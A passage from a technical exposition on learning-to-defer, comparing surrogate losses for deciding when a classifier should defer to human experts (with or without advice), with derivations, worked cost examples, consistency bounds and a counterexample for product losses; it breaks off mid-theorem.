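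Mozannar and Sontag also offer a variant that changes the true label's weight from 1 to a tuning parameter $\alpha$ on records where the human is right. A small $\alpha$ makes the classifier concentrate on cases the human gets wrong, which helps a model with limited capacity, but the weights no longer match the costs. For example, suppose that for some input label 1 is right 70% of the time and the human is right half the time on either label. With $\alpha=0.4$, the average weight of label 1 falls to $0.7\times(0.5+0.5\times0.4)=0.49$, while the weight of deferral stays at 0.50. A model flexible enough to reach the minimum would then defer these cases to a human who is right only half the time. Anyone who uses the variant should choose $\alpha$ by the whole system's cost on held-out records.

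Each training example needs only the input, the true label and the human's answer. An existing neural network needs just one more output and a different loss. Training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together because their scores are part of the same output vector.

### Other losses with the same weights

Nothing in these weights depends on the logarithm. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, keep Mozannar and Sontag's weights and replace the cross-entropy term with any loss $\ell$ for ordinary multiclass classification:

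$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\Big(\max_k c_k-c_i\Big)\,\ell\big(i,s(x)\big).$$

They prove that if $\ell$ is consistent for ordinary classification, the weighted sum is consistent for deferral. The weights are never negative, so a convex $\ell$ also gives a convex sum. They also assume that the costs have a known bound in order to measure how quickly the true cost falls with the surrogate.

One member of this family uses squared error. Up to a term that the scores cannot affect, its average at an input $x$ is

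$$W(x)\sum_i\big(s_i(x)-p_i(x)\big)^2,$$

where $W(x)$ is the total average weight and $p_i(x)$ is the action's share of it. The scores therefore converge on the probabilities themselves. Cross-entropy reaches the same probabilities after the scores are turned into shares, so with enough data and a flexible enough model the choice of loss makes no difference to the decision. It can matter with a small model or few records, since the two losses then penalise the remaining errors differently.

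Charusaie and colleagues allow a charge for using the classifier as well as for using the human. This would suit a large model that is expensive to run. The classifier's charge raises the cost of every label before the weights are computed.

### Several experts, derived from the loss

Mozannar and Sontag propose their loss and then prove that it leads to the right decisions. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong start from the deferral cost itself and rewrite it until the weights appear. There are $n$ labels and $J$ experts, and class $n+j$ means "defer to expert $j$". If $c_j$ is the cost of deferring to expert $j$ on a record, the policy pays

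$$L=\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\le n\}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}.$$

The first term charges 1 for a wrong label, and the second charges the cost of whichever expert the policy picks. A policy either outputs a label or defers, so $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\le n\}$ equals $1-\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)>n\}$. Substituting this gives

$$L=\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}-\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)>n\}+\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}.$$

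A policy that defers outputs no label, so its choice can't equal $y$. The product in the middle is therefore just $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)>n\}$:

$$L=\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}-\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)>n\}+\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}.$$

Deferring means picking exactly one expert, so $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)>n\}$ is the sum of $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}$ over the experts. The two sums combine:

$$L=\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}+\sum_j(c_j-1)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}.$$

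Finally, $\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=n+j\}$ equals $1-\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq n+j\}$, which turns every remaining term into a mismatch:

$$L=\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq y\}+\sum_j(1-c_j)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\neq n+j\}+\sum_j(c_j-1).$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the policy. Each weight is $C-c_i$ with $C=1$. The true label has cost 0 and weight 1, each wrong label has cost 1 and weight 0, and expert $j$ has cost $c_j$ and weight $1-c_j$. Replacing each mismatch with a smooth loss gives the training objective. With one expert and cross-entropy, this objective is Mozannar and Sontag's loss, provided that no cost exceeds 1.

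That condition is easy to violate. Mao, Mohri and Zhong assume that every expert's cost lies between 0 and 1, but they suggest an error term plus a fee as a natural cost. If an error costs 1 and the fee is positive, an expert who errs costs more than 1. In the running example, take the record whose true label is 1 and on which the human errs without the advice but not with it, and count the unaided and the advised human as two experts. Their costs are 1.05 and 0.09, so the weights of the four actions are 1, 0, $-0.05$ and 0.91. The identity still holds, but the negative weight can let training lower the loss without limit, just as $C=0$ would.

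Shrinking only the experts' costs to below 1 would remove the negative weight but introduce a bias, because human errors would then count for less than the classifier's. Raising $C$ for every action, as the running example does with 1.1, removes the negative weight without this bias.

### What the upper constant changes

Mozannar and Sontag subtract each cost from the largest cost on the record, while Mao, Mohri and Zhong subtract it from 1. Either choice keeps the average weights in the right order and the same distance apart. What changes is the total weight, and with it the size of the gaps between the probabilities. For the four-action example, again assuming that the advice never spoils a right answer, the results are:

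| Costs subtracted from | Total average weight | Probability of label 1 | Probability of advised human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 0.289 | 0.310 | 0.021 |
| Largest cost on the record (average 1.02) | 2.50 | 0.288 | 0.308 | 0.020 |
| 1.1 | 2.82 | 0.284 | 0.301 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 38.42 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.001 |

The advised human comes first in every row, but the lead shrinks as the constant grows. With cross-entropy, this happens because raising the constant by $\delta$ adds $-\delta\sum_i\log q_i(x)$ to the loss on each record. This term is smallest when all the shares are equal, so it pulls the scores together and makes the right order harder to learn from limited data.

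This is a reason to use a small constant. The smallest constant that keeps all of a record's weights at zero or above is the largest realised cost on that record. With this choice, a record on which every action costs the same has only zero weights and no effect on training. A fixed constant above that cost gives the record equal positive weights, so training on it pulls the actions' scores together.

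A fixed constant has an advantage when data are incomplete. Computing $1.1-c_i$ requires only the cost of action $i$, while finding the largest cost on the record generally requires the cost of every action, including those that depend on how the human would have answered with advice they were not shown. A known upper bound avoids this problem, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that a larger constant makes the cost estimates noisier when training compensates for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the observed ones.

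### A separate question for each action

All the losses so far make the actions compete for shares of a total. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each action. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, restate this one-vs-all loss and extend it to several experts. Let $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is small when $t$ is large and positive. With one human, the loss on a record is

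$$\phi(s_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-s_k)+\mathbf 1\{m=y\}\,\phi(s_\perp)+\mathbf 1\{m\neq y\}\,\phi(-s_\perp),$$

where $k$ runs over the labels and $s_\perp$ is the score for deferring. The loss pushes the true label's score up and the other labels' scores down. It pushes the deferral score up if the human was right and down if the human was wrong. With several experts, each has a deferral score and a pair of terms like the last two. The system still takes the action with the highest score.

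The 0-1 weights of Mozannar and Sontag are now the answers to these questions. When the loss is minimized, $1/(1+e^{-s_k})$ equals the probability that label $k$ is right, and the same formula with $s_\perp$ gives the probability that the human is right. In the example without advice or fees, these probabilities are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.72. They don't have to sum to 1, since the human and label 1 can both be right on the same case. Both losses lead to deferral here, but only the one-vs-all scores show each action's accuracy directly.

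Charusaie and colleagues' formula gives a different loss, even with a one-vs-all loss for $\ell$. It multiplies a complete set of yes-or-no terms by each action's weight, so on a record where the human is right it pushes the true label's score up in one set and down in the other. The minimum then corresponds to the shares 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. The order of the actions is the same, but the scores no longer measure accuracy.

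Verma and colleagues prove the softmax version consistent through the reduction to costs, as Mozannar and Sontag did. For the one-vs-all version, they instead use a general technique for splitting a multiclass problem into binary ones. They require a binary loss, such as the logistic loss, whose minimizer can be used to recover the true probability. Earlier work on plain abstention used a similar idea. According to Mao, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* broke the multiclass problem into binary problems with unequal costs, a type of problem she credits to Elkan (2001).

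As stated, the one-vs-all loss covers only errors, but there are two simple ways to add fees. One is to subtract the fee from the human's estimated accuracy before comparing it with the labels' accuracies. The other is to replace each yes-or-no answer with the fraction $(C-c_i)/C$, for both labels and experts. With $C=1.1$, the averages for the four-action example are 0.73, 0.36, 0.70 and 0.77, so the advised human again comes first. Using fractions only for the experts would make the comparison unfair, because the actions would be on different scales.

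### Training the classifier first

A hospital or a company often has a classifier already, and retraining a large model together with a deferral rule can take weeks or months. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, therefore keep the classifier fixed and learn only the deferral rule. The list of actions shrinks to "use the classifier's output", which is action 0, and one action for each expert. If $h(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\Phi_i$ is the smooth mismatch term for action $i$, the loss on a record is

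$$\mathbf 1\{h(x)=y\}\,\Phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\Phi_j .$$

These are again the weights $C-c_i$ with $C=1$, because the classifier's cost is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. At the running example's input, a good classifier outputs label 1, and action 0 has an average weight of 0.70. With a thousand labels and fifteen pairs of expert and advice, the shorter list reduces the number of scores needed for each input from 1,015 in joint training to 16 in the two-stage form.

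Mao and colleagues don't learn the score of action 0 either. They set it to the highest score that the classifier gives any label. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so fixing this one isn't restrictive if the experts' scores can take any value at each input.

Fixing the classifier can lower accuracy, however, because a classifier trained alone tries to do well on all cases, including those the human will take. Suppose 60% of cases belong to group A and 40% to group B. The human is always right on group A and right half the time on group B. The classifier is so simple that it can learn only one of two rules:

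| | Right on group A | Right on group B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Rule 2 | 50% | 100% | 70% |

Ordinary training picks rule 1. The best deferral rule then sends group A to the human and leaves group B to the classifier, and the system is right on $60+24=84$% of cases. Joint training of both parts would pick rule 2, the worse classifier, and the system would be right on every case. Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric version of this example, in which the classifier is limited to a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups with that boundary and is likely to separate the labels in neither.

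Compared with joint training, training in stages raises the error less as the classifier becomes more flexible. Charusaie and colleagues prove this for two labels, measuring flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For any class with VC dimension $d$, there is some population and some expert for which training in stages raises the error rate by at least $1/(d+1)$. With $d=10$, that is about nine percentage points. With well-chosen classes, the worst possible increase is at most the VC dimension of the deferral rules divided by $d$. These results compare systems that minimise the true error exactly, so they don't directly describe a network trained on a weighted loss. But the advantage of joint training also fell as the classifier grew when Charusaie and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of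 small images in ten classes, with a simulated human who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others.

Two-stage training also makes better use of scarce human answers. A hospital may have many X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis but only a few that a particular radiologist has read. Joint training on the losses above needs the radiologist's answer for every X-ray, while the first stage of two-stage training needs none. On CIFAR-10, two-stage training did better than joint training when most images lacked the human's answer. Charusaie and colleagues improved joint training by first teaching the network the labels of the images without human answers, but two-stage training still did better when human answers were few.

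Charusaie and colleagues propose another option, an algorithm that chooses which human answers to collect. It keeps a set of candidate models of where the human errs and collects human answers only for cases on which the candidates disagree. It then uses the surviving model to fill in the human's errors on the remaining records, and trains the classifier and deferral rule on the result. The guarantee requires the strong assumptions that one candidate predicts the human's errors perfectly and that some combination of classifier and deferral rule makes no mistakes.

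For most organisations with a capable classifier and few human answers, the two-stage form is the sensible starting point. Joint training is most useful when the classifier is small and the human is good at something that is hard for the classifier.

### Pairs of expert and advice

The March 2026 version of Montreuil and colleagues' *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* applies Mozannar and Sontag's weighting rule to a list of options that contains expert-advice pairs but no labels. An existing classifier can be added to the list as another expert, which gives a two-stage system with advice.

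The choice of constant matters more when the labels are left out. When they are included, at least one of them is wrong, so the largest cost on a record is never below 1. With only the human's two options from the running example, the costs on most records are 0.05 without advice and 0.09 with it, because the human is right either way. The weights are then 0.04 and 0. They are the same on the 16% of records where the human is wrong both times, but 0 and 0.96 on the 12% where only the advice makes the human right. The average weights are about 0.035 without advice and 0.115 with it, which gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77. With a fixed constant of 1.1, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52. Advice gets the higher probability with either constant, and the difference in average weight is 0.08 each time. Using the largest realised cost separates the probabilities much more clearly, but most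 of the total weight then comes from the 12% of records where only the advice makes the human right.

This reduction also applies to more tasks because its classes don't include labels. The experts can produce numbers or text, as long as a bounded loss compares their answers with the truth. A system that predicts numbers itself can't give each possible answer its own class, because there are infinitely many. Mao develops separate losses for that case, in both joint and two-stage forms.

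Adding advice requires more data. With three experts, the test on FEVER needed fifteen answers per claim, while ordinary deferral needs three.

The October version's main method picks one expert without advice as a reference and estimates three kinds of probability from the input. The first, $\hat p$, is the chance that the reference errs. For each other pair $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the chance that the pair errs when the reference is right, and $\hat b_i$ is the chance that it errs when the reference is wrong. The pair's expected error is then

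$$\hat v_i(x)=\big(1-\hat p(x)\big)\,\hat a_i(x)+\hat p(x)\,\hat b_i(x).$$

In the running example, the unaided human is the reference, so $\hat p=0.28$. If the advice never makes a right answer wrong, the advised human has $\hat a=0$ and $\hat b=0.16/0.28\approx0.57$. The expected error is then $0.28\times0.57=0.16$, and adding the fees of 0.09 gives a cost of 0.25.

The training loss is a sum of ordinary yes-or-no losses. Let $Z_0$ be 1 if the reference errs and 0 if not, let $Z_i$ do the same for pair $i$, and let $B(u,z)=-z\log u-(1-z)\log(1-u)$. For $N$ pairs, the loss on one record is

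$$\lambda\,B(\hat p,Z_0)+\frac1N\sum_{i\neq0}\Big[(1-Z_0)\,B(\hat a_i,Z_i)+Z_0\,B(\hat b_i,Z_i)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the influence of the reference. The costs play no part in this formula. Montreuil and colleagues add the fees only when the system compares the pairs, so this method, unlike the weighted losses, needs no retraining when a price changes. If the advice fee in the example doubles to 0.08, the advised human's cost rises to 0.29 and the system can use the new figure at once.

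### The reductions side by side

All the methods below assume that the experts will behave after deployment as they did in the training data, and that all errors and fees are measured in the same unit. The table lists each method's additional requirements.

| Reduction | Actions | Weight on one record | What each record must show | Does the classifier train jointly? | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
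| Mozannar and Sontag, general costs | Each label; defer | Largest cost minus own cost | True label; human's answer | Yes | Finite costs; cross-entropy loss |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 0-1 case | Each label; defer | 1 for the true label; 1 for deferral if the human is right; otherwise 0 | True label; human's answer | Yes | Errors are the only cost |
| Charusaie and colleagues | Each label; defer | Largest cost minus own cost | True label; human's answer | Yes | Bounded costs; any consistent multiclass loss |
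| Mao, Mohri and Zhong | Each label; each expert | 1 for the true label; 0 for other labels; 1 minus cost for each expert | True label; every expert's cost | Yes | Costs between 0 and 1 |
| One-vs-all, as in Verma and colleagues | Each label; each expert | None; a yes-or-no target for each action | True label; every expert's answer | Yes | Errors are the only cost; a binary loss that reveals probabilities |
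| Two-stage, Mao and colleagues | Use the classifier; each expert | 1 if the classifier is right, otherwise 0; 1 minus cost for each expert | True label; classifier's output; every expert's cost | No, it trains first | Costs between 0 and 1 |
| Montreuil and colleagues, March version | Each pair of expert and advice | Largest cost of any pair minus own cost | Every expert's cost under every advice option | No, all experts are fixed | Bounded costs |
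| Montreuil and colleagues, October version, weighted loss | Each pair of expert and advice | Fixed bound minus own cost | Every expert's cost under every advice option | No, all experts are fixed | A known bound on all costs |
| Montreuil and colleagues, October version, main method | Each pair of expert and advice | None; estimated error for each pair, with fees added afterwards | The reference's error, and the errors of the other pairs (some may be missing) | No, all experts are fixed | Bounded task loss; known fees |

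## When does minimising the weighted loss give the best decision, and when does a similar loss fail?

Training minimises the smooth loss, but the goal is to minimise the true cost. A loss is called consistent if driving it to its minimum also minimises the true cost. Weighted cross-entropy is consistent when the model can produce any scores at any input. A closely related loss, with separate trained parts for choosing the expert and choosing the advice, may not be consistent.

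### Why the minimum ranks actions by cost

Fix an input $x$. As before, $q_i$ is the share that the model's scores give to action $i$, $W(x)$ is the total average weight, and $p_i(x)$ is the action's part of that total. The average loss at $x$ is

$$-\sum_i \bar w_i(x)\log q_i = W(x)\Big[-\sum_i p_i\log p_i+\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big].$$

The scores affect only the second sum in the bracket, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, because the logarithm is concave and so $\sum_i p_i\log(q_i/p_i)$ can't exceed $\log\sum_i q_i=0$. The loss is therefore lowest when the shares equal the probabilities $p_i(x)$.

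With a fixed constant $C$, those probabilities are $(C-\bar c_i(x))/W(x)$, so actions with higher probability have lower expected cost. If some $p_i$ is zero, finite scores can only approach the minimum, but they rank the actions correctly once the loss is close enough to it.

### How much an imperfectly trained model can lose

Real training stops short of the minimum. Call the remaining distance $u$, the surrogate excess: the model's average loss minus the lowest average loss any model could reach. In Theorem 8 of the March 2026 version, Montreuil and colleagues bound the extra true cost in terms of $u$. For cross-entropy and an unrestricted model, with $W$ for the mean of $W(x)$ over all inputs, the bound is

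$$\mathbb E[c_{\pi(X)}]-\mathbb E[c_{\pi^*(X)}]\;\le\;\sqrt{2Wu}.$$

The proof starts from a known result for ordinary multiclass classification: the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. Under the reduction, the true cost is $W$ times an error rate, plus an offset, and the weighted loss is $W$ times an ordinary cross-entropy. An excess weighted loss of $u$ is therefore an excess cross-entropy of $u/W$, so the excess error rate is at most $\sqrt{2u/W}$ and the excess true cost is at most $W\sqrt{2u/W}=\sqrt{2Wu}$.

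The argument at a single input is short. Suppose the policy picks action $a$ when $b$ is best. Then $q_a\ge q_b$, and so

$$p_b-p_a\le(p_b-q_b)+(q_a-p_a)\le\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the last sum is at most the square root of twice the divergence. Multiplying both sides by $W(x)$ turns the left side into the extra cost and gives the bound.

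In the four-action example, $W=2.82$, so even a surrogate excess of 0.01 gives a bound of $\sqrt{2\times2.82\times0.01}\approx0.24$ on the excess cost. The best action has a cost of 0.25, so the bound allows any action with a cost up to 0.49. This rules out only label 2, which has a cost of 0.70.

The bound is loose here. Label 1 can tie with the advised human only if the surrogate excess at this input is at least 0.00076. The threshold is 0.0020 for the unaided human and 0.10 for label 2. With an excess of 0.01, the worst possible choice is therefore the unaided human, which costs 0.08 more than the best action, a third of what the bound allows. But an excess of 0.01 is still too large to guarantee the right choice between two actions whose costs differ by 0.05.

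Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed loss requires a surrogate excess four times smaller. Nobody can compute $u$ from a training run either, because the lowest possible loss depends on the unknown probabilities $p_i(x)$. The bound is useful for showing that the method approaches the best policy as the surrogate excess shrinks, but not for measuring how good a particular trained policy is.

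The bound also worsens as $W$ grows. Raising $C$ from 1.1 to 10 raises $W$ to 38.42 and the bound to 0.88, which is more than the 0.45 separating the best action from the worst. Longer lists of actions have the same effect. The October version has a bound without this weakness, proved for ordinary deferral among fixed experts:

$$\mathbb E[c_{\pi(X)}]-\mathbb E[c_{\pi^*(X)}]\;\le\;2\sqrt{Cu}.$$

One can prove this bound by comparing only the chosen action and the best one, whose weights are each at most $C$. The number of other actions therefore doesn't matter, and the same bound holds when the list includes labels and advice. In the example, the bound is 0.21. With the fifteen pairs of expert and advice in the FEVER test, it would be much tighter than the March bound.

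### Other losses with a guarantee

The March version proves bounds for a whole family of smooth losses. One member, the mean absolute error, replaces each mismatch with $1-q_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(1-q_i).$$

The average of this loss at $x$ is $\sum_i q_i\,\bar c_i(x)$, plus a term that doesn't depend on the scores. The sum is the expected cost of a policy that picks its action at random, with the shares $q_i$ as probabilities. With $N$ actions, the largest share is at least $1/N$. So if the action with the largest share costs $\Delta$ more than the best action, the random policy's expected cost is at least $\Delta/N$ above the best. The excess cost of always taking the action with the largest share is therefore at most $N$ times the surrogate excess, with no square root in the bound.

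This loss is harder to minimise by gradient descent, because it isn't convex in the scores and its slope with respect to the score of action $i$ is proportional to $q_i$. If a good action starts with a tiny share, that slope is almost zero, and the model may never learn to choose it.

The main method of the October version estimates error probabilities and adds the fees afterwards, so its guarantee takes a different route. If the system picks the wrong pair, the extra cost is at most the estimation error for the chosen pair plus the estimation error for the best pair, because the fees are known exactly. For $N$ pairs, a task loss of at most 1 and a weight $\lambda$ on the reference expert's term, Montreuil and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

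$$\sqrt{\max\{N,\,2/\lambda\}\;u}\,.$$

Here $u$ is the excess of that method's own loss, so it isn't comparable with the excess of weighted cross-entropy. A small $\lambda$ weakens the bound because the estimated error of the reference enters the estimate for every other pair. With fifteen pairs and $\lambda$ of at least $2/15$, an excess of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.39.

### When the model can't represent every policy

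All this supposes a model that can produce any scores at any input. A real network has a fixed size, and a hospital may insist on something simpler still. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that training can choose from. A model in $\mathcal H$ might do well at any one input while no single model does well at all of them. The minimizability gap measures this conflict:

$$M(\mathcal H)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E[\text{loss of }h]\;-\;\mathbb E_X\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E[\text{loss of }h\mid X]\Big].$$

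The first term is the lowest average loss of any single model, and the second is the lowest average loss when we can choose a different model for each input. The true cost and the smooth loss each have their own gap.

In the earlier example with a hard and an easy input, the lowest cost for a model that can't tell the two apart is 0.175 instead of 0.15, so the gap for the true cost is 0.025. For weighted cross-entropy with $C=1.1$, the gap is 0.043.

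The full form of the March bound includes both gaps. If $u_{\mathcal H}$ is the surrogate excess over the best model in the class, then

$$\text{cost of }\pi-\text{best cost in }\mathcal H+M_{\text{cost}}\;\le\;\sqrt{2W\,(u_{\mathcal H}+M_{\text{loss}})}\,.$$

In the example $W$ is about 3.0. Even with perfect training, so that $u_{\mathcal H}=0$, the right side of the inequality is about 0.51, though the trained policy is only 0.025 above the ideal. When the gap of the smooth loss is large, the inequality holds but is nearly useless, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy in the class.

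Montreuil and colleagues add a corollary that, when both gaps are zero, the policy's cost tends to the best possible cost if the surrogate excess tends to zero as the data grow. In the proof, they take a zero gap to mean that the class contains policies as good as the Bayes-optimal one, but this requires a further condition. A class with a single model has zero gaps, because that model is the best in its class both overall and at every input, yet the model may still be very poor. The corollary holds if the class has zero gaps and can also produce every possible ordering of the actions at each input.

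### A perfect policy that training misses

Realizable consistency is a more modest requirement for a restricted class of models. A loss meets it if, whenever some model in the class makes no mistakes, minimising the loss over that class finds a model that makes none. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proved in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) that the two best-known deferral losses, the cross-entropy loss of Mozannar and Sontag and the one-vs-all loss, lack this property.

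A small example shows what goes wrong with the first. Label 1 is always the true label. The human is right on 90% of cases, and the model can't tell which cases those are. Only errors are penalised. The model's scores for label 1, label 2 and deferral can't vary with the input and must be a multiple of either $(1,0,0)$ or $(10,0,11)$. With any positive multiple of $(1,0,0)$, the model always outputs label 1 and is never wrong, while with any positive multiple of $(10,0,11)$ it always defers and is wrong on 10% of cases.

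Mozannar and Sontag's loss is $-\log q_1-\log q_\perp$ on records where the human is right and $-\log q_1$ on the rest, where $q_\perp$ is the share for deferral. The lowest average loss is 1.94 on the first pattern and 1.39 on the second, so training ends with the policy that always defers, although a perfect policy was available.

An unrestricted model that minimised this loss would give the right answer. The average weights are 1 for label 1 and 0.9 for the human, so its shares would be 0.53 and 0.47, and it would output label 1. But on the records where the human is also right, the loss is low only when label 1 and deferral both have large shares. The perfect pattern can't give deferral a larger share than label 2, and scaling it up makes $-\log q_\perp$ grow without limit.

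Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proposed a loss that is low when the model favours either correct action. It is $-\log(q_y+q_\perp)$, up to a constant factor, on records where the human is right and $-\log q_y$ where the human is wrong. In the example, this loss falls to zero as the multiple of $(1,0,0)$ grows but never gets below about 0.10 on the second pattern, so training now moves toward the perfect policy.

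They could not settle whether the new loss was also Bayes-consistent, which means consistent for an unrestricted model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, when errors are the only cost. They derived a family of losses that contains it. With $c$ for the cost of deferring on the record and $\Psi$ for a non-increasing function such as $-\log t$, the loss is

$$c\,\Psi(q_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(q_y+q_\perp).$$

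The proof of realizable consistency rests on two facts. First, any mistake makes this loss at least $\Psi(2/3)$. If the system outputs a wrong label, that label's share is at least as large as the true label's and deferral's, so those two shares sum to at most two thirds. If it defers to a human who is wrong, the true label's share is at most half. A policy with a loss near zero therefore makes almost no mistakes. Second, multiplying all the scores of a perfect model by a large number sends its loss to zero, provided $\Psi(t)$ tends to zero as $t$ tends to 1. The model class must allow this scaling, as linear models and most neural networks do.

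### Fees change which loss is safe

The logarithmic version of this loss stops being Bayes-consistent once deferring costs something other than the human's errors. Suppose label 1 is right on 70% of cases with some input, label 2 on the other 30%, and the human is always right but charges 0.27. Label 1 costs 0.30, so the system should defer. With two labels the average loss splits into one part for each label's share, and setting the slope of the first part to zero gives

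$$q_1=\frac{0.7\times0.27}{0.7\times0.27+0.3\times0.73}\approx0.46 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.14 for label 2, which leaves 0.40 for deferral. The fully trained system outputs label 1 and pays 0.30.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that with $\Psi(t)=1-t$ and any cost between 0 and 1, the extra cost is at most $n+1$ times the surrogate excess, where $n$ is the number of labels and $n+1$ is the number of actions. With this choice, the loss is again the mean absolute error. Apart from terms that the scores can't affect, it equals the weighted loss with $1-q_i$ for each mismatch, and so equals the expected cost of a policy that picks action $i$ with probability $q_i$.

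This gives both kinds of consistency with advice in the list of actions. If some model in the class takes the best action at every input, with no ties, multiplying its scores by a large number brings the random policy's cost down to the best possible cost. Any model that gets close to this minimum has nearly the best possible cost when it takes its top-scoring action. The argument holds even if the best possible cost isn't zero. This matters because, when every consultation has a cost, a policy can reach zero cost only by never deferring. The drawback is the poor slope described above.

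Having several experts causes a further problem, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) solve by restricting $\Psi$. With $J$ experts their loss on a record is

$$\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j+1-J\Big]\Psi(q_y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\Psi(q_y+q_{n+j}).$$

When two experts are both right at no cost, the first bracket is $-1$. If $\Psi$ is the negative logarithm, training can then lower the loss without limit by pushing the true label's share to zero and dividing the rest between the experts. So for two or more experts, Mao and colleagues require $\Psi(t)$ to tend to 1 as $t$ tends to 0, which excludes the logarithm. They prove realizable consistency under this condition. For $\Psi(t)=1-t$, they also prove a bound for restricted classes, which implies Bayes consistency as well. They also derive two-stage losses that have both kinds of consistency for two experts, and for more than two under extra assumptions.

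Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has a bound with minimizability gaps but isn't realizable-consistent. In ordinary classification, if the class contains a perfect model, the gap is zero, because scaling up that model's scores drives the loss to zero at every input. But scaling up a perfect deferral policy can send Mozannar and Sontag's loss to infinity, as in the example, so the gap remains. Madras and colleagues' loss is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent.

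The difference is hard to see in tests on real data. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three datasets, penalising only errors and running each test three times. System accuracy was 96.3% with Mozannar and Sontag's loss and 96.8% with the best of the new losses on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small images with human labels, 91.6% and 92.2% on a hate speech dataset, and 66.3% and 66.8% on COMPASS. These gains of about half a percentage point are close to the variation between runs, and the one-vs-all loss, which isn't realizable-consistent, also reached 92.2% on the hate speech data. No policy was perfect on these datasets, so the tests don't meet the condition under which the new losses have an advantage. The structure of the costs is a better guide to choosing a loss, because weighted cross-entropy handles fees correctly and the logarithmic version of the newer loss doesn't.

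### One part for the expert, another for the advice

The deferral decision reads naturally as two decisions: who takes the case, and what that person sees. It is tempting to build the loss in the same way. Take two experts and one piece of advice. A routing score $s_r$ picks expert 2 when it is zero or above and expert 1 otherwise. For each expert $j$, an advice score $t_j$ buys the advice when it is zero or above. The true cost is a sum over the four pairs, each pair's cost multiplied by one indicator for the expert and another for the advice. Replacing every indicator with an exponential that is never smaller gives the product loss:

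$$e^{-s_r}\big[c_{1,0}\,e^{-t_1}+c_{1,1}\,e^{t_1}\big]+e^{s_r}\big[c_{2,0}\,e^{-t_2}+c_{2,1}\,e^{t_2}\big].$$

This recipe follows well-known work on prediction with a reject option, and each step looks harmless. Montreuil and colleagues show in the October version that it can choose the wrong expert. Let the costs at some input be as follows:

| | No advice | With advice | Lowest cost | Lowest value of the bracket |
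|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best decision is expert 1 without advice. To see what training does, first minimise each bracket over its advice score. For a row with costs $u$ and $v$, the minimum of $u\,e^{-t}+v\,e^{t}$ is at $t=\tfrac12\log(u/v)$, where its value is $2\sqrt{uv}$. For expert 1 this gives $t_1\approx-1.10$, which correctly means no advice, and a value of $2\sqrt{0.09}=0.60$. For expert 2 it gives $t_2=0$ and a value of 0.40. The routing score then has to minimise

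$$0.60\,e^{-s_r}+0.40\,e^{s_r},$$

and the minimum is at $s_r=\tfrac12\log1.5\approx0.20$. That is positive, so the case goes to expert 2, at twice the necessary cost.

Half of expert 1's 0.60 comes from advice that nobody would request. At the best advice score, the advised cost is multiplied by $e^{-1.10}=1/3$, so it still adds $0.90/3=0.30$. A score low enough to remove this term would multiply the unaided cost of 0.10 by a large number. If the advice were less harmful, with an advised cost below 0.40 for expert 1, the routing would be right, although the option of advice would still be irrelevant.

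More data or a larger network can't fix this, because the scores that minimise the objective make the wrong choice. The routing objective is 1.00 at $s_r=0$ and about 0.98 at its minimum, so any set of scores whose objective is within 0.02 of the minimum chooses expert 2. The failure isn't specific to exponential losses. With logistic losses, where $\log(1+e^{-t})$ replaces $e^{-t}$ and $\log(1+e^{t})$ replaces $e^{t}$, the two rows come to 0.325 and 0.277, and the minimising scores still choose expert 2.

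Both versions of the paper turn this into a general theorem. Let $C$ be the upper limit on costs. Theorem 6 of the March version concerns product losses with logistic advice terms. For every $b$ between 0 and $C$ and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $C-b$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that with the cost rows

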